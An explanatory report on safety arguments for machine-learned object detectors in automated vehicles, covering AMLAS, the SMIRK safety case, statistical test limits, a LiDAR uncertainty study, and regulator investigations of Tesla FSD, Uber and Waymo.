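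Whether a failure counts as a limit of the intended function or as an attack depends on intent, which the detector can't observe. If a runner's reflective strips prevent a car from braking, that is a limit of the intended function, but if someone wears the same strips to hide from cars, it is an attack, even though the car behaves identically. The same distinction applies between flashing lights on a parked ambulance and flashing lights that an attacker has placed beside the road.

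Borg and colleagues see good reasons for handling safety and security together. A developer could also describe the hazard without mentioning intent, for example as "a high-contrast pattern covers part of the vehicle ahead". The safety team would then have to test for the pattern whatever its cause. This still wouldn't cover patterns optimised against the detector.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

These standards leave much of the detail to the developer. A method from the University of York, described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), combines a development process with reusable patterns of argument. It covers models that learn from labelled data before they go into use, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), which includes nearly all current object detectors. It has six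 stages:

1. **Scoping.** Developers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on the learned model, and in what conditions.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into requirements for the model's performance and robustness, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
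4. **Learning.** They train the model and check it on the internal test set.
5. **Verification.** They test it on the verification set, which must have had no influence on training.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the complete system and test whether the vehicle meets its safety requirements.

Each stage produces its own part of the argument, and if any stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. The process involves 34 documents, datasets and other items.

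### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, so the one Borg and colleagues wrote for SMIRK is unusually useful. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. A radar finds an object and calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then tests whether the object resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does.

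The operational design domain is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. They rated a miss as more severe but easier for the driver to correct, because the driver can still brake after a miss but can't easily undo sudden braking.

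The data came from 4,928 simulated scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The pedestrian scenes used only eight human figures, and no figure appeared in more than one dataset. The team trained the detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Engineers from another company then verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. This is a stricter test than splitting similar images at random, although three new figures are very few.

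The table gives the main requirements and the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

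The first row understates the detector's performance because it also counts images without pedestrians. In images with a pedestrian, the detector found the pedestrian 99.9% of the time on its own and about 98% of the time with the monitor.

The last row is more troubling because the limit in the results table is looser than the one in the written requirement. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences had that many misses, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement's. Borg and colleagues still conclude that the system meets all its requirements.

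### The monitor's side effects

The detector needed a monitor because it produced too many false detections on its own. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds objects like those in its training data more accurately than others, so a large error suggests that an object is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. The monitor rejected every simple shape in the verification data.

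The monitor also rejected correct detections of people, which added 2,762 misses over all distances. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, while the detector and monitor together missed him in 2,600, or about 4% of the images he appeared in. The training data contained nobody in work clothes, which is probably why the monitor classed him as unfamiliar. The team's log of known errors includes distant children and partly visible pedestrians but not the worker.

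Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, even if the first rejection was wrong. The team switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

None of this caused a problem in the tests of the complete system. The team chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians to cover every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant child. The car braked at the first possible moment in all of them, including four with the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios where the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked for the simple shapes.

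Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this shows little about real roads. The simulator contains only what someone has scripted, so the detector never had to ignore a bin, a shadow or a poster. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The team gave security a low priority and left attack tests for later. They also warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK is valuable mainly because outsiders can check its safety argument against the evidence.

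### From missed frames to crashes

SMIRK's safety case doesn't derive its 93% from a tolerable number of crashes. The figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team checked that it worked in their simulator. Salay and colleagues criticise this kind of gap in earlier safety cases and propose a calculation to fill it. For each hazard, they multiply three terms:

crash probability ≤ chance that the misses cause a crash × chance of enough misses in the situation × frequency of the situation

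In the stopped-car case, they set the first term to 1, so every approach with at least 14 missed frames, out of up to 55, counts as a crash. For the second term, they took KITTI scenes with a car ahead and counted how often the detector missed it. They counted separately for crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres.

| Scenes | Test images | Car missed | Upper limit (99% confidence) | At least 14 misses in 55 frames |
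|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of driving, which gives a combined crash probability of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres, so the crash rate could be as high as one every 5,000 kilometres. That rate would be terrible, but it is an upper limit based on cautious assumptions. For example, fourteen scattered misses would not make the tracker lose the car. The researchers analyse only this hazard and leave the acceptable level of risk to the rest of the safety case.

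The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. That share is high mainly because there were only 67 test images. If a larger test lowered the upper limit for crowded scenes to 6.7%, the calculated risk would fall more than eightfold without any change to the detector.

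A weaker part of the calculation is the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 10,000 were missed in every frame, crashes with those cars alone would equal the total the calculation allows. SMIRK's results also suggest that misses cluster. The detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres, so if its misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more. The measured figure was roughly 70 times higher.

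This calculation and SMIRK's safety case would complement each other. Salay and colleagues connect the detector's errors to crashes without testing a car. Borg and colleagues did not calculate a crash rate, but they tested the braking in simulation.

### What is still in dispute

Engineers disagree about when to write the argument. Loba and colleagues report that many in the car industry still assemble it at the end from existing documents, and that some read ISO 26262 as permitting this. UL 4600 instead suggests using the safety case to guide development from the start. Loba and colleagues favour the second approach because an argument written last tends to fit whatever evidence is available. In the stopped-car example, a team that began with the argument would know before collecting data that it needed more crowded test scenes.

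They also disagree about how to make an argument convincing. Salay and colleagues want each step to follow mathematically from the ones below it, with judgement needed only for the evidence at the bottom. Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, also permits calculation but puts more emphasis on looking for objections, called defeaters. The developer must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. For the stopped car, the defeaters would include "misses are not independent" and "the road is wet".

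Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, accept this approach but object that it has no standard way to check that an argument is complete. They examine three phases (requirements, testing and use after release) under six headings taken from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. They also criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and for not fully addressing systems that keep learning on the road.

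Loba and colleagues instead derive ten requirements for the structure of the argument. Among other things, the argument should cover the hazards, the vehicle's whole life and the developer's safety culture, and it should keep compliance with the law separate from voluntary conformance with standards. It should also explain terms and background that insiders take for granted, so an outside assessor can follow it.

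Better templates would help prevent omissions, but they can't ensure that the contents are right. SMIRK's safety case includes all 34 AMLAS items and still has the mismatch between 1% and 3%. Looking for defeaters seems more likely to catch such an error, if the person looking has a reason to want to find one.

A system that drives with a single learned model may not produce a list of detected objects, which would leave no missed frames to count in a safety argument. Chen and colleagues warn that such systems lack validated standards.

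### Training data and attack tests as evidence

Active learning is relevant to the safety case at the data stage of AMLAS. Under SMIRK's requirements, the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A record of how a query function selected rare vehicles or night scenes could support a claim that the data are complete, but showing that the detector learned from them requires a test.

Test images need a different selection rule from training images. The calculation by Salay and colleagues assumes a representative sample of each driving situation, but a query function picks unusual images, so a miss rate measured on them would be a poor guide to ordinary driving. Developers should therefore choose test images at random within each situation and collect extra images of rare situations.

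Each round of active learning also produces a new detector, so earlier test results no longer apply. Salay and colleagues designed their argument so that only the frame-level figures need recalculating. Developers can reuse the test images, but if they use the detector's mistakes on those images to decide what to label next, the verification set has influenced training and no longer meets the AMLAS condition.

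A failed attack is only weak evidence that a detector meets a robustness requirement, but a successful one is a clear defeater. It's hard to include attacks in a crash probability. The frequency of crowded scenes can be estimated from recorded driving, but nobody can estimate how often someone will put a patch on a stopped car. An attacker may also choose the time and place where a patch would do the most harm. A developer could avoid the problem by making a conditional claim, such as "if a stopped car carries a patch of up to this size, our car still stops from 40 km/h". To support this claim, the developer would need to run adaptive attacks on the detector and then braking tests with the printed patches. The AdROD and PBCAT papers do not report such tests for cars.

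## How is a safety argument tested, and what have failures on the road shown?

A safety case such as SMIRK's depends on test results, and even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If a detector misses a fraction *p* of the stopped cars it encounters, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

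*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a developer whose detector encounters 300 stopped cars without a miss can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. To claim less than one miss in a million, the developer needs about three million encounters without a miss, or about 4.7 million with one miss. If there is one stopped car every 500 metres, as Salay and colleagues assumed, three million encounters take 1.5 million kilometres of driving. The claim then covers only that version of the software and the mix of roads, weather and cars on those drives.

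### Why frames don't count as encounters

Counting video frames would make three million easy to reach, but the rule of three requires independent encounters, and misses tend to cluster in neighbouring frames, as SMIRK's results suggested. A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent observations a set of frames is worth:

effective number = frames ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

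Here *m* is the number of frames per recording, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in frames of the same recording. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the frames succeed or fail together.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) used 6,019 frames from nuScenes, taken from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If *ρ* were 0.5, those frames would be worth about 290 independent ones. A test with no misses would then support a miss rate below 1%, not the 0.05% that 6,019 independent frames would support. The number of independent frames could even be below 150, because some scenes come from the same drive and share a vehicle, a day and the weather.

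### Test sets chosen for difficulty

To estimate the miss rate on the road from a test set full of hard images, a developer has to weight each situation by how often it occurs:

road miss rate = sum over situations of (share of encounters × miss rate in that situation)

Suppose 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night, but half the test images were taken at night. If the detector misses 4% of pedestrians at night and 0.1% by day, it misses 2.05% in the test. On the road it would miss 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%.

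This correction works only if the developer knows how common each situation is and chose the images within each situation at random. If someone picked the images because an earlier detector had failed on them, the developer cannot tell what share of night driving they represent. Weighting also cannot provide a miss rate for a situation that is missing from the test set.

Patel and Jung point out a way to avoid estimating the share of each kind of weather. If a detector meets a limit in each kind separately, it also meets that limit in any mix, provided that the recordings of each kind are representative. But this requires enough independent recordings of each kind.

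### Does a LiDAR target still hold far away or in rain?

Patel and Jung's study (October 2026) tests whether a LiDAR detector that meets a target in one condition still meets it in another. To meet the target, the detector must keep the average share of false detections among the cars it reports in a frame below a set limit.

To meet such a target, the software can discard detections it is unsure about. The researchers trained four copies of the PointPillars detector, each from a different random starting point, and kept an object only if at least three copies reported it. They measured uncertainty in two ways. One was how much the copies disagreed about the box:

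uncertainty = 1 − average IoU over all pairs of boxes

The other was one minus the copies' average confidence. The software then rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The test has three steps:

1. On recordings from one condition, such as clear weather, try thresholds from the strictest upwards. Keep the last one that meets the limit with 95% confidence before the first failure.
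2. Use that threshold unchanged on recordings from another condition, such as rain.
3. Calculate a range for the share of wrong detections there. If the whole range is below the limit, the target holds. If it is all above the limit, the target fails. Otherwise the data can't settle the question.

Patel and Jung did this in both directions for three pairs: near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, plus looser limits of 5% and 10% to see where the test would produce a result.

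Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when each frame was counted as independent, but only 5 did when whole recordings were counted instead, all at the 10% limit. The table shows the minimum number of recordings that the formula requires, assuming none contains a wrong detection.

| Limit on wrong detections | Recordings to choose a threshold | Recordings to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
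| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

After some scenes were set aside, nuScenes provided 68 scenes for choosing a threshold and 67 for testing it. Only 9 to 12 in each group were rainy. KITTI provided about 20 drives for each step. Two of the most widely used driving datasets are therefore too small to show that this detector meets even the 1% limit in a single condition.

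The frame counts overstate the evidence but still suggest where problems lie. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen on near objects often failed on far ones, and those chosen in clear weather often failed in rain. In one test, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. But a common measure of how well uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.856 (1 is perfect), so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the failure.

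Any threshold that met the 1% limit in a new condition did so by rejecting at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector that reported nothing would also meet the limit, so Patel and Jung recommend a second target for the share of real cars whose detections reach the planner.

Their figures may not apply to other detectors. They tested one design on one class of object, and trained the nuScenes copies for only about half the usual time. Together those copies found 40% of the labelled cars. The researchers identified rainy scenes by the word "rain" in the dataset's descriptions. Those scenes differ from the clear ones in place and traffic, so the rain itself may not have caused the extra errors.

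### Searching for unknown hazards

Patel and Jung's test applies only to conditions that somebody has already thought of. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) used language models to look for hazardous situations that nobody had listed.

They didn't test a car or an object detector. Their subject was a simulated robot in a round room, which had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. It sensed its surroundings with seven LiDAR beams and had learned to navigate by trial and error on random layouts. The search ran on a laptop:

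1. A language model writes four layouts of tiles and obstacles, following a written description of the room, the robot and its safety requirements.
2. A second, different model criticises each layout, and the first model revises it.
3. A simulator runs each layout 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or misses over a quarter of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar layouts. If not, it writes something unlike the recent ones.

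Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these generated layouts with 512 from each of two random methods. The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs on the two random sets. On the generated layouts, it completed fewer runs and hit more obstacles. Some of the worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, and in one of these the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs.

It's not clear how much of this was due to clever placement. The language model usually used the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random methods used fewer on average. Random layouts with the same numbers would have been a fairer comparison. The model also sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit.

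The researchers also use the model's own descriptions of the layouts to identify what triggers a failure, which seems risky. One revised layout came with a note that the model had removed some obstacles near the start to make it more reliable. Collisions fell from 144 to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2.

All the obstacles stood still, so the method would need much more work before it could test a car in traffic. It fits most naturally into a safety case as a way to find defeaters. It can't supply a failure rate, because it deliberately repeats the layouts that cause failures.

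### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A safety argument for a car supervised by a driver can still hold if the detector fails in fog, as long as the system notices the problem and warns the driver in time. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does this. FSD is a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added degradation detection software to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough.

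NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began in October 2024 with four crashes. In one of them, a Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By the time the first phase closed in March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

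A late alert is of little use because the driver needs time to react and brake. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car travels 42 metres while the driver reacts and 55 metres while braking, 97 metres in all. At full speed it would cover that distance in 3.5 seconds, so an alert one second before impact can't prevent the crash. If fog hides the stopped vehicle until it is 60 metres away, even an alert at the moment of detection comes too late, so the system has to warn the driver about the fog before it detects the vehicle.

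On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* explains that the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall, so it has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect. The agency was also examining whether six more crashes were related.

Tesla says its software has improved. It began work on an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. At the time NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also claimed in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates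 the loss of vision from glare.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had earlier defended the removal of radar. He said that radar had begun to add noise to a camera system that had become very good, and that people drive with their eyes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* counters that radar works well in the conditions where cameras work poorly. Whether radar would have prevented these crashes depends on how the software would have combined its data with the camera data.

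Nobody outside Tesla knows how far the 3.2 million vehicles have driven with FSD in fog or glare, so it is unclear whether nine crashes is a low number. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

NHTSA next sent Tesla a letter on 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 numbered requests and a deadline of 12 August. Several concern the driver's role in the safety argument. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and how Tesla tested the effect on drivers. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla does state on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make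 the car autonomous.

On the same day, the agency closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The two problems may be related, since reducing false alarms can increase misses. In the July letter, the agency also asks Tesla which changes it made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased misses.

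EA26002 was still open when a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. The closure was marked with cones, flares and emergency lights. The car hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played any part. If the driver's account is right, an alert would have had to wake him as well as come in time.

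### A pedestrian in Tempe and a pole in Phoenix

In the Tesla case, the doubtful claim is that the system detects when it can't see. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her in good time. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

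The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 109 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car at that speed can stop in 33 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

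The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent stops after false alarms, and the car covered about 19 metres during that second. Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive while Uber's system was driving.

The crash disproved the claim that the car brakes for any road user it detects in time. Testing recall alone would not have exposed this failure, because the sensors did detect the pedestrian. The supporting claims about classification, tracking and prediction were false, and so was the fallback claim that a human operator would step in. The operator had been looking at her phone. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

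In May 2024, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix struck a wooden utility pole at about 13 km/h while pulling over. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles the next month. It attributed the crash partly to the low damage score the software had given the pole, which meant that the software treated a collision with it as unlikely to do much harm, and partly to the map, which showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. The safety claim that failed was that the car correctly judges which objects it must not hit, not simply that it detects them. A driverless car needs some such judgement, or it would brake hard for a plastic bag, but the developer has to test it separately from detection.

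When a company issues a recall to update its cars, it also claims that the update removes the fault. A later Waymo recall has put that claim in doubt. By 17 November 2025 Waymo had finished installing an update meant to keep its cars stationary for stopped school buses. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) reports that most of the violations found in the regulator's earlier investigation happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Its concern was that the cars passed the buses illegally, not that they hit them.

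The rule of three also applies to repairs. If cars with the old software passed one in 100 stopped buses, showing that the new software does better would take about 300 independent encounters without a violation.

### What regulators ask for

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator, NHTSA, mostly examines evidence after the cars are on the road. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, complies with federal safety standards, and began commercial service with it in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit will examine the technical data behind the certification and how far the certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

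Crash reporting is the main standing requirement for driver assistance and automated driving, and it was crash reports that prompted the Tesla investigation. More detailed demands come case by case. In the July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for, among other things:

- the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear light, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time from when something first obscures the view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages;
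- counts of correct and incorrect decisions by the degradation software, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data;
- the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each relevant update;
- monthly mileage by model and driving mode since July 2024.

This is much of the evidence that a safety case for FSD in poor visibility would need. However, the letter includes no pass mark for any of it, and it applies to one investigation, not to every manufacturer. Its questions also don't cover mileage in fog or glare, so the answers may not be enough to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

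Tesla faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it fails to answer fully, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The public may learn little from the answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

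After the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing automated vehicles on public roads. Submission was voluntary at the time. The international type-approval rules that Loba and colleagues describe go further by requiring a safety argument in advance, so a regulator can question a claim such as "the system warns the driver in time" before anyone relies on it. In the Tesla case, NHTSA sent its detailed questions more than two and a half years after the fatal crash.
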